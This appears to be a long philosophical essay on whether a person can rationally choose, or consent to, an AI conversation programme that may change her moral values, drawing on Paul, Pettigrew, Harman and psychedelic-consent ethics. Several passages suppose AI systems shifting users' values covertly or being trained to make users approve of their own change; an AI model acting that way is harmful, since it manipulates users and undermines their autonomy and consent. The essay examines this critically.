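According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agnes Callard objects that Paul's proposal cannot explain why one discovery is worth more than another. Ruth would discover just as much by becoming cruel as by becoming kind. Callard's alternative is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value she only partly understands. A beginner who wants to become a wine connoisseur doesn't yet know what she is trying to taste. But she has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason to pursue something good that she cannot yet properly appreciate, and this is enough to make her first lessons rational.

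Callard's account describes much moral growth, and it would fit Ruth if she had long felt that her sympathies were too narrow and had signed up to widen them. But in the story the company invited her and could not say which views she would end up with, whereas an aspiring wine connoisseur at least knows she will learn about wine. The account also depends on the person's own effort, and it is hard to say how much of the work Ruth does if a very fluent AI system leads the conversation every evening. She might later say sincerely that she had been aspiring to impartiality all along, but the conversations may have taught her to say that.

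Ruth Chang, whom the same encyclopedia discusses, thinks that a choice can itself transform the person who makes it. If someone's reasons for and against an option don't settle the choice, Chang thinks she can commit herself to one side by an act of will. That commitment gives her an additional reason to choose that side and makes her the kind of person for whom the choice is rational. Our Ruth could commit herself in this way to being someone who puts her moral views at risk, without knowing how they would change.

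Some philosophers doubt that an act of will can produce reasons. Even if it can, it does so only when the other reasons don't settle the matter, and a person who puts her family first may have plenty of reason to decline. Chang's account also covers only the change Ruth makes by signing. Her later belief that devotion to family is favouritism comes from six months of conversations rather than an act of will.

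Ullmann-Margalit is more sceptical about reasons, but offers more practical advice. She thinks people can't make big decisions by rational calculation but can still make them reasonably. One way is to replace a big irreversible step with smaller ones they can back out of, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Ruth could try the conversations for a week, stop for a month, and then decide whether to go on. This is sensible advice, and the break would give temporary effects, like those in the American experiment, time to fade.

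A trial period protects Ruth well against effects she dislikes, but it doesn't protect her if the experience changes what she dislikes, because she might be free to go back and no longer want to. Her earlier self rated the two lives 5 points apart. If the change is spread evenly over 180 evenings, it comes to less than 0.03 points an evening. She would hardly notice that, and each time she decided whether to continue, she would be using standards that had already shifted a little.

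### Averaging the earlier and later selves

None of these proposals includes a rule for how much each of Ruth's two ratings should count. Pettigrew tries to provide one, after rejecting some simpler rules. One rule he rejects is to judge a choice by the values a person will have when she lives with the result, which he thinks gives too little weight to her present values.

Another approach is to ask which values Ruth would like to have. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a very serious man called Giang wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so that he would have a reason to spend time with a friend who strikes a better balance. Ruth doesn't wish to care less about her family. Even if she did, Pettigrew doesn't think that wishes about one's own values should automatically override those values.

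A third rule is to go by the correct values, but Pettigrew finds it implausible that there is a single correct set. The idea that there is one is more tempting for morality than for careers, since many people believe that some moral views are mistaken. But the rule would help Ruth only if she had reason to think that the AI system would move her towards the correct values.

Pettigrew treats a person as a kind of corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the current chief executive and decides for all of them. She can use her own beliefs about what is likely to happen, because all the selves want true beliefs and she has the latest evidence. She cannot simply use her own values, because the other selves don't share them and could reasonably complain. Instead, for each way her life might go, she takes a weighted average of the ratings that the selves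 in that life would give it, with weights that add up to 1. She then uses these averages to calculate expected value in the usual way.

In Ruth's case, let *w* be the weight on her earlier self, which leaves 1 − *w* for her later self. The changed life then scores

3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*.

If her values stay the same, both selves rate her life 8, so the average is 8 whatever the weight. Now let *p* be the chance that the conversations change her. Accepting scores

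*p*(9 − 6*w*) + (1 − *p*) × 8 = 8 + *p*(1 − 6*w*),

while declining scores 8. Accepting is better only if 1 − 6*w* is above zero, which means that *w* must be below one sixth. (This assumes that the evenings themselves are neither a pleasure nor a burden, and that there is only one way in which she might change.)

The chance of change does not affect whether Ruth should accept. Whether it is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, she should accept if *w* is below one sixth and decline if it is above. The chance affects only how much better or worse accepting is, so it would not help her decide if the company told her exactly how often people change. The threshold is one sixth because her earlier self rates the new life 5 points below the old one, while her later self rates it only 1 point above 8. Accepting is therefore better only if the later self counts more than five times as much as the earlier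 one.

Pettigrew discusses a similar case in which a woman called Aneri is choosing between becoming a conservation officer, which she rates 5, and joining the police, which she rates 3. Police work would teach her to value conformity, and she would then rate it 10. She should join if she gives her present self less than five sevenths of the weight. But this threshold depends heavily on the 10. Pettigrew says that police work would suit her new values only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her present ones. If we replace the 10 with 5.5, which fits that description, the threshold drops to one fifth.

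### Where could the weight come from?

The formula doesn't supply the weight, and reasonable ways of choosing it can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose Ruth is 40, expects to live to 85, and gives every year of her adult life since 18 the same weight. The 22 years before the conversations then make up about a third of the total, which is more than one sixth, so she should decline. If she counts only the years still to come, her earlier self gets only the six months of the programme, and she should accept.

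It therefore matters whether past values should count. Some philosophers think they plainly shouldn't, because it would be odd to choose a career today to please the person one was ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. He describes Roshni, a young woman whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education. Roshni can reasonably let her grandmother's hopes influence her decision about going to university, and Pettigrew thinks people can owe something similar to past selves who made sacrifices for them. Ruth's earlier selves presumably made such sacrifices to build up the savings that her later self gives away.

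Pettigrew also suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and beliefs, and to selves whose values are closer to one's own. Without the second adjustment, a sufficiently enthusiastic later self could outweigh all the others. If the conversations made Ruth so zealous that she rated her new life 100, accepting would win for any *w* below about 0.95, and a company could make almost any change look rational by making its customers ecstatic about it. But Pettigrew doesn't say how fast a future self's weight should fall as her values move further away, and whether accepting is rational could depend on that.

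He regards these as considerations for people to reflect on when they set their weights. He finds hardly any rules of rationality that require particular weights, and says the few constraints he accepts are closer to moral ones. Pettigrew's Cardiff University post likewise says that the duties we have to our other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room". This is a fair position, since people differ in how attached they are to their present values, and it is not obvious that any of them is making a mistake. But it means Ruth can use the method to learn what her decision depends on, not whether to sign.

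It also requires more foresight than Ruth has. Pettigrew acknowledges that the result can depend on how finely a person describes the possible outcomes, so he recommends including every detail that any of her past, present or possible future selves would care about. That is only tedious in an ordinary choice, but Ruth would have to list things that she doesn't care about yet and may never have thought of.

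### Can one scale measure both selves?

Ruth's two ratings may not be comparable, because her earlier and later selves may use different scales, just as twenty degrees is pleasant in Celsius and freezing in Fahrenheit. If her later self simply gives high marks more freely, her 9 might be worth only 7 on the earlier self's scale, and then no weight would make accepting the better choice. If it is worth 14, accepting is better for any weight below six elevenths.

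In a 2022 paper summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that Pettigrew's method assumes that such comparisons make sense. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that these comparisons are hard to make.

Pettigrew anticipated this difficulty. In his solution, which he calls matching intervals, people compare differences. After the change, Ruth might judge that her rating of a life spent helping strangers had risen by exactly as much as the gap she used to see between that life and one spent near her parents. Two such judgments, about different outcomes, would be enough to put both selves on one scale. An easier solution would be to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1, but then a man who kept imagining worse tortures would push up his rating of lemon ice cream without liking it any better.

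Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make these comparisons. That may be true once their values have changed, but Ruth has to decide beforehand. She could ask former participants to make the comparisons for her, but they would rely on their memories of how much they used to care, which the conversations may also have altered.

Paul's other objection is that the method treats a person's future selves as third parties, although Ruth is deciding about her own future. Weighing several people's interests is a familiar problem, but it differs from deciding who to become. Pettigrew seems content with the comparison, and people who save for old age may well feel that they are looking after someone else. In his Cardiff post, he points out that Hume also doubted that a person is a single unchanging self, as Buddhist teaching does on some readings, and he describes what we owe our later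 selves as something like a moral duty.

However, if Ruth's later self is like another person, Ruth is consenting partly on behalf of someone who has not agreed to anything.

### What a good gamble leaves open

Suppose that Ruth settles on a weight of one tenth for her earlier self. If change is certain, accepting scores 8.4 and declining scores 8, so on Pettigrew's method it is rational for her to accept. Now suppose that the company never shows her a form and instead changes her secretly, through the app she uses for recipes. The ratings, the chance of change and the weight are all the same, so the change still scores higher. But the company has wronged her, which it would not have done, or not so clearly, if she had agreed. The calculation therefore doesn't measure whatever her agreement contributes.

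The same is true if she refuses. Ruth might settle on a weight of one half, while the company's analysts think one tenth is more sensible. Even if they have good arguments, they must not go ahead. Paul says something similar about people who don't want children and hear from others that they would be happier as parents. Such a choice is about what kind of person to be, and Paul thinks no one else, including experts, should make it for them.

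The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. If so, Ruth would have a complaint against a brother who hid the form from her. The duty is less helpful in judging what the company may do, because the company is running the system that changes her, not just leaving her alone. It matters whether she is still making herself into someone new or the company is doing it.

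Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have discussed what changing preferences mean for rational choice at length, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. (He has also adapted his averaging method to judge nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others.)

If Ruth were considering a move abroad and expected her values to drift towards those of her new neighbours, she would only have to decide whether the move was worth it. Nobody would need her permission for the drift. But the company needs her permission if six months of these conversations are the kind of intervention that requires consent. The mystery box example shows that a person can bet sensibly on an outcome she doesn't understand. Whether she can also authorise someone else to bring about that outcome depends on how much understanding consent requires.

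## Can consent be informed if the result cannot be known in advance?

Ruth can probably give the company permission to change her without knowing who she will become, but judging beforehand whether the change would be right for her is much harder. Medical ethicists have debated this most closely for psychedelic-assisted therapy, in which a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin or LSD with a therapist's support, often to treat depression or addiction.

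### The argument that patients cannot give informed consent

In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) begins with two functions of informed consent in medicine. It gives the doctor permission, so that the treatment doesn't violate the patient's rights, and it helps the patient choose a treatment that fits her values. Outside medicine, permission usually requires very little understanding. Someone who orders champagne in a club without asking the price has agreed to pay for it, and a drunk man who bets his savings on one spin of roulette has agreed to lose them. Medicine sets a higher standard because doctors know much more than their patients and have a duty to look after them. The patient must understand whatever is material to her decision, such as a risk of infertility, but she doesn't need to know the gauge of the needle.

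Jacobs argues that psychedelic therapy has effects that are clearly material to a patient's decision but that no patient can understand in advance. Some are strange sensations, such as losing the boundary between oneself and the world, but he points out that any mind-altering medicine is new to someone who has never taken it. He thinks the special problem is that the treatment may change what patients care about. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18 per cent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent said they had changed for the worse. For relationships with other people, 25 per cent reported a change for the better and 7 per cent a change for the worse. Other researchers found that participants became more open to new experiences for weeks or months, and at least one patient became a vegetarian and stayed one.

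His best example is a trial of psilocybin for people who wanted to stop smoking. They smoked 18 cigarettes a day on average and had typically tried to quit seven times. Many of those who succeeded said afterwards that quitting was one of the least important things the study had done for them. They had joined an experimental drug trial to quit smoking, and once they had quit, they cared more about the trial's other effects.

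Jacobs acknowledges that the evidence has gaps. Participants judged their new values after acquiring them, so the 18 per cent may include people who would have been dismayed by the change beforehand. Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024), in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, add that none of the studies was designed to measure whether the experience was transformative in Paul's sense. Still, some of the reported changes are large. *Navigating groundlessness*, a later interview study, cites a survey in which half of the atheists who had taken the psychedelic DMT said they were no longer atheists.

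Jacobs rejects the objection that his standard is too high and that a patient is informed enough if she knows she cannot understand part of the treatment beforehand. He replies that a patient either understands the material facts or doesn't, and that we would not accept this kind of ignorance about any other treatment. People also marry without being able to imagine married life, but a spouse is not a professional with a duty of care towards a vulnerable client.

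The point about marriage is fair. The comparison with other treatments is less fair, because a patient who doesn't understand an ordinary operation would usually understand it if it were explained better, whereas a psychedelic therapist, like Ruth's company, may already have explained everything that can be explained.

Jacobs concludes that patients can validly permit the treatment as long as they understand its broad nature and nobody misleads them. He says doctors cannot help them work out whether it fits their values, and that such help cannot be required because it is impossible.

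That last step does not follow. A sleeping man cannot consent to a tattoo, but the tattooist still needs his consent. When a condition is impossible to meet, the right response may be to leave the person alone. In medicine there is usually a reason to act, because the patient is ill. Jacobs (2025), in *Excusing Psychedelics and Accommodating Psychedelics*, points out that doctors already treat unconscious accident victims on implied consent, and three-year-olds on someone else's consent. He regards these as different ways of meeting the same ethical standards. But Ruth is awake, adult and well, so neither suits her case.

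### Knowing what a change is for

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, answers Jacobs without asking for a lower standard for informed consent. The paper contrasts a severely depressed patient with one of Paul's examples, a saxophonist who has been blind from birth and is considering an operation that would let him see. He likes the life he has built around sound and touch. Sight might improve that life or wreck it, and he cannot tell which. The depressed patient doesn't know what a psychedelic experience is like either, but she knows that she cannot bear to go on as she is and that her whole outlook needs to change. She can understand that the transformation is her way out of the illness without being able to imagine what it will be like.

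Villiger models this argument on McKinnon's about gender transition, which reduces the choice to four outcomes: a person transitions or doesn't, and is happy or unhappy afterwards. Many trans people know from long experience that they will not be happy if they don't transition. If we count happy as 1 and unhappy as 0, not transitioning scores about 0. Transitioning scores *q*, the unknown chance of being happy afterwards, which is better than 0 however small it is. The person doesn't need to know *q*, but she needs to be right that the worst outcome of transitioning is hardly worse than her present life.

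A psychedelic might leave a patient worse off, so Villiger adds evidence about risks and benefits. One meta-analysis found that 57 per cent of patients responded to treatment and 45 per cent went into remission. At two research centres, 0.9 per cent of participants had negative symptoms after their sessions, and a review of 43 studies found no serious long-term harm directly caused by the drug. If we take these figures at face value, the patient should refuse only if a bad outcome would be at least about 63 times as bad as a good outcome would be good.

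These figures are probably too favourable, though. Some of the 57 per cent would have improved anyway. Some trial participants whom Jacobs interviewed described distressing problems with their identity and relationships in the months and years afterwards, which were missing from the trials' records of adverse events. If we use the 5 per cent who said their values had got worse, the ratio falls from 63 to about 11. Treatment could still be worth the risk for someone who is desperate, but the trials have measured relief from depression much better than the kind of harm Jacobs is worried about.

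Villiger cautions that the argument may not apply to every patient, because trials exclude people with psychotic or bipolar disorders and provide screening, preparation and support that ordinary clinics may not. The argument also requires patients to suffer badly from their present condition, and Villiger doubts that most smokers do. Villiger cites the same trial as Jacobs, arguing that if smoking had been making the participants miserable, they would surely have put quitting near the top of the list afterwards.

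That inference is doubtful, because the list reflects their views afterward, when their priorities may have changed. Seven failed attempts suggest that they cared a great deal about quitting when they signed up. A depressed patient might likewise come out of treatment less depressed and say that this mattered less than her new sense of the sacred, but it wouldn't follow that her depression had been bearable.

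Kious and colleagues think the problem is overstated, because patients need adequate understanding rather than full understanding, and consent can be valid even when a crucial fact is missing. They describe a doctor, Dr Smith, who tells her patient everything she knows about a new diabetes drug. Neither has any reason to suspect that the supply is contaminated, and the drug poisons him. Kious and colleagues say that his consent was still valid and informed, because the doctor did everything she reasonably could. Dougherty, who thinks that consent can fail without anyone being at fault, would probably disagree. Dr Smith is clearly blameless, but it seems odd to say that her patient consented to taking a poison when he had agreed to take a medicine.

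They also argue that transformation is a matter of degree, since reading a novel or watching the news could change someone's life, and that a distinction that might apply to everything is useless. But risk is also a matter of degree, and surgeons still warn patients about a 5 per cent chance of sterility while leaving out remote possibilities. A company could treat the chance of a deep change in values the same way.

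### How far these arguments apply to AI

Jacobs's argument applies to an AI company only if the company owes its users something like the care a doctor owes patients. If it is more like the club that sells champagne, permission is enough, and Ruth has given it. A company whose chatbot suggests a pasta recipe is probably like the club. Ruth's company is closer to the doctor, since it knows far more than she does about what its programme does to people, and she is letting it affect something very important to her. It would be strange if the company needed only her permission because it had never promised to look after her.

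Like McKinnon's argument, Villiger's doesn't help Ruth, because she is already happy with her life. Nobody has a record of the risks and benefits of six months of moral conversation with an AI system. Ruth also talks to it at home, without having been screened and without a therapist present.

A record for people like Ruth would also be hard to compile. Patients agree, both while depressed and after recovering, that their depression is bad, so researchers can count its disappearance as a benefit. Ruth's earlier and later selves would disagree about whether giving away the money for her parents' care was a benefit of the programme or a terrible side effect, so researchers would have to choose between their judgements before they could total the results.

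Some users are more like Villiger's patients. Suppose Martin has spent ten years in a racist movement. His daughter no longer speaks to him, he is sick of hating people, and he asks an AI system to help him stop. He knows what the change is for, and he and his later self would probably agree that it was an improvement. He meets the first of Villiger's conditions, and a company could meet the third by giving him a human counsellor and checking on him regularly. But the company could not show him a favourable record, because nobody has run the trials. He might also turn out like the smokers and lose much of his interest in his daughter along with his hatred.

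In some respects, it is easier to consent to being changed by conversation than by psychedelics. Villiger, in *How to Make Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy Safer*, explains that the drugs impair patients' ability to make decisions, control the experience and resist other people's influence. Ruth is sober and can close the app. A single psychedelic session can also change someone irreversibly, whereas her change is gradual. Villiger accepts that people can consent to gradual changes such as those in psychotherapy, partly because they can reconsider at each stage and leave.

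Psychotherapists cannot say at the start where therapy will go, so they have long explained things as they come up and let the client stop. Jacobs doubts that this solves the problem, and quotes Saks and Golshan, two writers on psychoanalysis, who compare psychoanalysis to a religious conversion, after which a person no longer wants to go back. A trial period would fail Ruth for the same reason. It might work better for Martin, as long as he still wants to be rid of his hatred.

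### What a company could tell its users

Many doubts about psychedelic consent are unrelated to transformation. *Ethical Issues and Recommendations in Psychedelic Research and Practice*, a review that found sixteen articles on consent, reports concerns about media hype and pressure from enthusiastic researchers, as well as about experiences that cannot be described. A company can choose to avoid hype and pressure. The unpredictability of long-term change is harder to deal with, and *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, another review, still lists it among the problems for disclosure.

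Ethicists have proposed several ways to improve the consent process. Smith and Sisti would tell patients about possible effects, such as feeling they have lost themselves or becoming more spiritual. Smith and Appelbaum would let them talk to former patients. Jacobs would add that the treatment may be among the most meaningful experiences of their lives, that not everyone is glad of it, and that the illness they came with may later seem unimportant. He would also replace the term "informed consent" with something like "reflective commitment". Villiger wants patients to understand that the transformation is part of how the treatment works, but warns that other people's stories may shape the experience. That risk seems at least as great with AI, since an hour with a delighted former user might begin to change Ruth's mind.

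Adapted to AI, these proposals suggest five things that Ruth's form should cover.

The company can already tell her that her values may shift. It should add that this can happen even if nobody intends it, since Rahman and colleagues found a shift after conversations with a chatbot that had no persuasive aim. For the consent form to be honest, the company would also have to disclose that no one knows whether months of conversation produce a lasting change.

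Nobody can tell her from the existing experiments in which direction her values would change, or by how much. The experiments were short, and in one of them Teng and colleagues chose the direction themselves. A company could find out by following its own users for a year. It should report the spread of results as well as the average, because if half its users became much more devoted to their families and half much less, the average change could be zero.

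A forecast for Ruth herself would be more useful, because she may belong to a group that the general figures don't fit. To make one, the company would have to build a profile of her values, which many people would dislike. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people see chatbots that infer their values from casual conversation, 85 per cent of participants were concerned about companies creating such profiles. The researchers argue that a privacy policy is not enough and that users must give explicit consent, see what the system infers about them and be able to withdraw consent. They also point out that users who complain about relatives help to build profiles of people who never agreed to it; in Ruth's case, these would include her parents.

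The company could easily ask earlier users how they judged the change, but it could also easily miscount their regret. Sharma and colleagues test whether a user's values have been distorted or have developed legitimately. Signs of distortion include a user later saying that the AI talked her into a moral view, while a new view that fits her deeper commitments counts as development. To count as actual distortion, the user must connect her regret to the AI, so someone who says only that she has been questioning her values lately is excluded. That is reasonable for researchers who want to avoid false alarms, but a company that used the same test to report regret would make its programme look safer than it is.

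A satisfaction rate also leaves out how users felt before they changed. The company could ask new applicants, before their first conversation, to read accounts of how former users now live and say how they would feel about ending up like that. Ruth might then learn that most people who finish are glad, but most people about to start are horrified by the prospect. She would know that the two groups disagree, though not which one to listen to. No one appears to have published such ratings for AI.

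*Who chose the direction* matters more than the others, and the company can find out most of it from its own records. Ruth may have asked for a particular change, the company may have chosen one, or the direction may be an accident of how the engineers trained the system. If a charity were paying the company to make users more generous to strangers, Ruth would want to know, and no philosophical puzzle about transformative experience would excuse not telling her. An accidental direction is harder to disclose because the company may not have noticed it, but the company could test for one before launch.

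The company should tell Ruth how she can leave at any time, and make leaving easy. It cannot promise that leaving will restore her old values, because nobody has tested whether people who stop after several months return to theirs. Ruth might reasonably weigh the decision differently if she knew that they did not.

The company could honestly supply the first of the five today, along with most of the fourth and the practical half of the last. The case of Dr Smith suggests that missing facts need not invalidate Ruth's consent, but Dr Smith had no reason to suspect the poison. An AI company has good reason to suspect that its programme changes people, and could investigate. Kious and colleagues require anyone seeking consent to do everything they can to support a good choice. A company fails to do this if it avoids studying its users so that it has less to disclose. It could instead follow Villiger's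 advice for psychedelic clinics, which is to start with a small group under close supervision, relax the supervision gradually, and stop if the balance of risk and benefit becomes unfavourable.

A more detailed consent form would not have shown Ruth what it is like to see family devotion as favouritism. But it might have made her permission more meaningful by telling her who was guiding the change in her values and how little anyone knew about what they would become. A warning may not weaken the influence it describes, so its main use is to help people decide whether to begin.

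### May a company refuse to change someone?

Suppose Ruth has read all this and still wants to go ahead. Akhlaghi (2022) argues in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* that others have a duty not to interfere with such choices, because people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become. In one example, Jack wants to stay in his village and considers trying to stop his girlfriend Jill from going away to university. He can't justify this by saying that university would be bad for her, because neither of them knows what it would be like for her, and it is unclear whether her present or her future interests should count. Akhlaghi thinks the right rests on the value of making oneself, which Jill can do by choosing to find out who she will become, even though she can't control the result.

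Other moral reasons can outweigh the right. For example, others may stop someone from going on a killing spree, even if he wants to find out how it would change him. The more likely a choice is to affect someone's core values, the stronger the reasons for interfering must be, so keeping someone from going to university requires a stronger justification than keeping her from trying her first cheeseburger.

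Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as a form of interference. Someone may argue too early or too forcefully for another person to think for herself, or may pretend to know what the experience would be like for her. The University of Cambridge gives everyday examples of advice that could violate the right, such as telling a friend not to take a job or move abroad. This seems too strict if it covers ordinary frank advice, though Akhlaghi allows that it can matter whether the person asked for the advice. But his worry does apply to an AI system that argues tirelessly against a user's plan to have a child, and equally to one that does the same in favour of Ruth's programme.

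Refusing to provide a transformative experience is different from interfering with someone's choice to have one. A woman who turns down a marriage proposal prevents her suitor from discovering who he would have become as her husband, but he had no right to discover it with her. Similarly, the company can turn Ruth away without coercing, deceiving or trying to persuade her. It would violate Akhlaghi's duty if it lied to discourage her, or tried to stop her from joining a convent or a philosophy class instead.

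The AI's reasons for refusing still matter. If it tells Ruth that she would hate the result, it claims to know something it doesn't, and the claim is probably false, since most people in her position end up glad. It would do better to say that it cannot yet tell her what the programme does, or that her parents might be the ones harmed. Neither reason requires it to know better than Ruth what is good for her.

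Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends the matching right not to have a transformative experience. He argues that people have made themselves who they are and are entitled to affirm that and stay as they are. He thinks parents would wrong a strong student of seventeen by making him skip his last year of school to start university early, even if he would be happier there. Compulsion in Silver's sense can be as mild as taking a job in a very different culture and simply expecting one's spouse to come along, which he also thinks is wrong.

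This right could matter to many more people than Akhlaghi's. Few people will ask an AI company to transform them, but many may have to use a chatbot for work. If long use turned out to change people's values deeply, an employer who required it would be imposing that change on employees, even if they had all read the warning.

In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025) doubt that Akhlaghi has found a new right. On their reading, the right cannot hold for many transformative choices and would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. But they agree with him that interference in such choices is justified less often than people think. Whoever is right, ordinary respect for an adult's decisions already rules out the company tricking Ruth into the programme or out of it.

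Martin is harder to turn away. Refusing him would not violate his rights, but it would leave him with a life he hates, and that is a reason for the company to help him if it can do so safely. At present the company has no way of knowing whether it can help him safely.

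## Does later approval count if the AI produced it?

If the company asks Ruth in spring whether she minds what it did to her, she will say she is grateful. Other people have good reason to respect the way she now wants to live. But her gratitude is weak evidence that the company treated her properly, because the conversations that changed her values also made her grateful.

### The appeal of asking afterwards

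Later approval seems to avoid the problem with consent. In autumn, Ruth could not know what it would be like to live by her new outlook. In spring she knows, and she still remembers the old one, so she seems better placed than anyone to compare them. People often trust this kind of hindsight. If a father makes his daughter practise the piano until she is sixteen, and at thirty she thanks him for it, most people would take her thanks as a sign that he was right.

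When an adult thanks her parents for forcing her to take piano lessons, her thanks are convincing partly because she might not have given them. Plenty of adults resent such lessons, so the lessons don't reliably produce gratitude. If a programme left everyone grateful whatever it did to them, their gratitude would be no evidence of whether it had treated them well.

In the extreme case of brainwashing, a cult leader might lock a man up and work on him to make him adore the leader. The man escapes and denounces the leader if the leader does this badly, but thanks him if he does it perfectly. If later approval were enough to make a value change legitimate, the leader's only mistake in the first case would be not brainwashing the man thoroughly enough. Users' thumbs-up ratings have a milder version of this weakness, and engineers who trained an AI system to maximise people's satisfaction at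 the end would be rewarding it for changing people thoroughly enough that they approve.

A defender of later approval could require more than gratitude. On a view of autonomy that Pettigrew attributes to Gerald Dworkin, a person's goals are her own if she endorses them after reflecting on them and on how she came to have them. This is a better test because many victims of manipulation would be appalled to learn what had happened to them. Ruth might be less grateful if she found out that a charity had paid the company to make her generous.

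But a thorough enough change can also alter what a person thinks of the method. The cult member may know exactly what the leader did to him and believe he needed it. Ruth now thinks that strangers matter as much as her family, and she might decide that the help they are getting justifies a little manipulation.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

Later approval can be a poor guide even when nobody has manipulated anyone. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, asks when a person can infer what she should do now from how she will feel later. One evening Harman was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, and concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby could reason the same way. She would love the child and be glad she had it, yet this doesn't show that she should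 conceive now.

If a drug would make someone ruin her life while feeling delighted about it, her delight would be unreasonable, so she can ignore it when deciding whether to take the drug. The young mother, by contrast, may see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still not wish her child away. Harman thinks this preference is entirely reasonable once the child exists, but would have been unreasonable beforehand, when there was no child to love.

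Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be no worse at judging the matter then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle is more plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given question doesn't change. But what someone can reasonably prefer changes with whom she loves and who she has become.

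Another of Harman's examples is closer to Ruth's case. Someone who rather likes being lazy and challenging authority considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. She knows that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would come to value being like that. Harman doesn't think this is a good reason to join, though she admits it may look like one. On her account, future gladness loses its force as a reason if it comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. This may be true of Ruth in spring, when she looks back at the woman who was saving for her parents' care and cannot identify with her.

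A simpler explanation is that nobody can justify an action by something the action itself brings about. Harman doubts that this covers every case. There may be actions that a person ought to take but would wish she hadn't taken, and would be glad to have avoided. She would then prefer to have refrained whatever she did, so her preference wouldn't depend on her choice, but it would still be a bad reason to refrain. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist. The rule is also too strict if taken literally, since physiotherapy brings about the pain relief that justifies it.

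Harman herself explains that approval is useful when it is a sign of something else. She will be glad she worked on her paper because working on it is the better choice, which is also why she should do it. Ruth may be glad because her new life is better or because the programme has turned her into someone who likes it, and asking her whether she is glad will not tell us which.

Harman is writing about what a person should choose, not what others may do to her. But if Ruth's future gratitude is a poor reason for her to sign, it is hard to see how it could entitle the company to go ahead after she refused.

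### "As judged by themselves"

Governments face a similar problem when they nudge people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes cases in which this works well. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so he is glad that his doctor sends him reminders. Ted smokes and has failed to quit. He stops after the government puts pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets, because he cannot bear to look at them. Both men wanted the result beforehand and are pleased with it afterwards.

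Other cases are harder. Jonathan enjoys making phone calls while he drives, until vivid warnings change his mind so completely that he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Mary likes her default health plan, which is cheap and has limited cover, but she would also have liked an expensive plan with better cover if that had been the default. She had no preference before, so whoever sets the default determines which plan she will approve of.

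Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother, and grants that it isn't entirely comforting if planners can pass the test by altering people's preferences. But he thinks the test still limits what planners may do, because a nudge that people dislike afterwards fails it. To choose between nudges that both pass, he suggests measuring people's welfare directly or finding out what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, doubts the standard itself, because Thaler and Sunstein appeal to what people would prefer without their errors, but behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options for removing the errors to reveal.

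Ruth did have a clear preference, but Sunstein's suggestions don't help her much either. Researchers could not measure her welfare without siding with either her earlier or her later self. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) call the test "indeterminate" for transformative choices in general, because people may be happy whichever way they choose. Ruth would have been content if she had never signed. Paul and Sunstein think a measure of welfare might still settle such cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the outcomes can be compared.

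Sometimes the test gives a definite answer that seems wrong. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) takes this objection from a 2019 version of Paul and Sunstein's paper. The government nudges someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting. She comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government steered her towards a goal she didn't have, knowing that the nudge would give her that goal.

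Asking people both before and after would protect Ruth, who would have been horrified in autumn. Pettigrew compares this "happy parent" with an "unhappy parent" to show that asking twice still isn't enough. The numbers are each parent's ratings of the two lives.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
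| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after she adopts, so a nudge to adopt passes the repaired test. But she rates her life as a parent at only 12. If she had stayed childless, she would have kept her old values and rated her life at 120, with slight regret about not having children.

Pettigrew would ask at both times, but use the weighted averages from his theory of choice instead of the person's ratings at that moment. He gives the earlier self three quarters of the weight. For the unhappy parent, adopting then scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge is not legitimate. For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is more than 12. The nudge is legitimate if adopting also has the higher average afterwards, which it does if she then gives her new self more weight than her old one.

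This is odd, because Pettigrew used the happy parent to show that the original test was too lenient. He can reply that the weights are the parent's own, so the government isn't imposing its view of how much her later self should count. But the result depends heavily on the 128, so a nudger such as Ruth's company could raise the average enough to change the result by making people ecstatic.

Harman gives a reason not to count intensity in this way. She describes a mother of four who is only just managing and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. The mother would be intensely glad if she had the child but only mildly glad if she didn't, because loving a child stirs stronger feelings than having made a prudent choice. Her stronger gladness doesn't show that having the child is the better choice.

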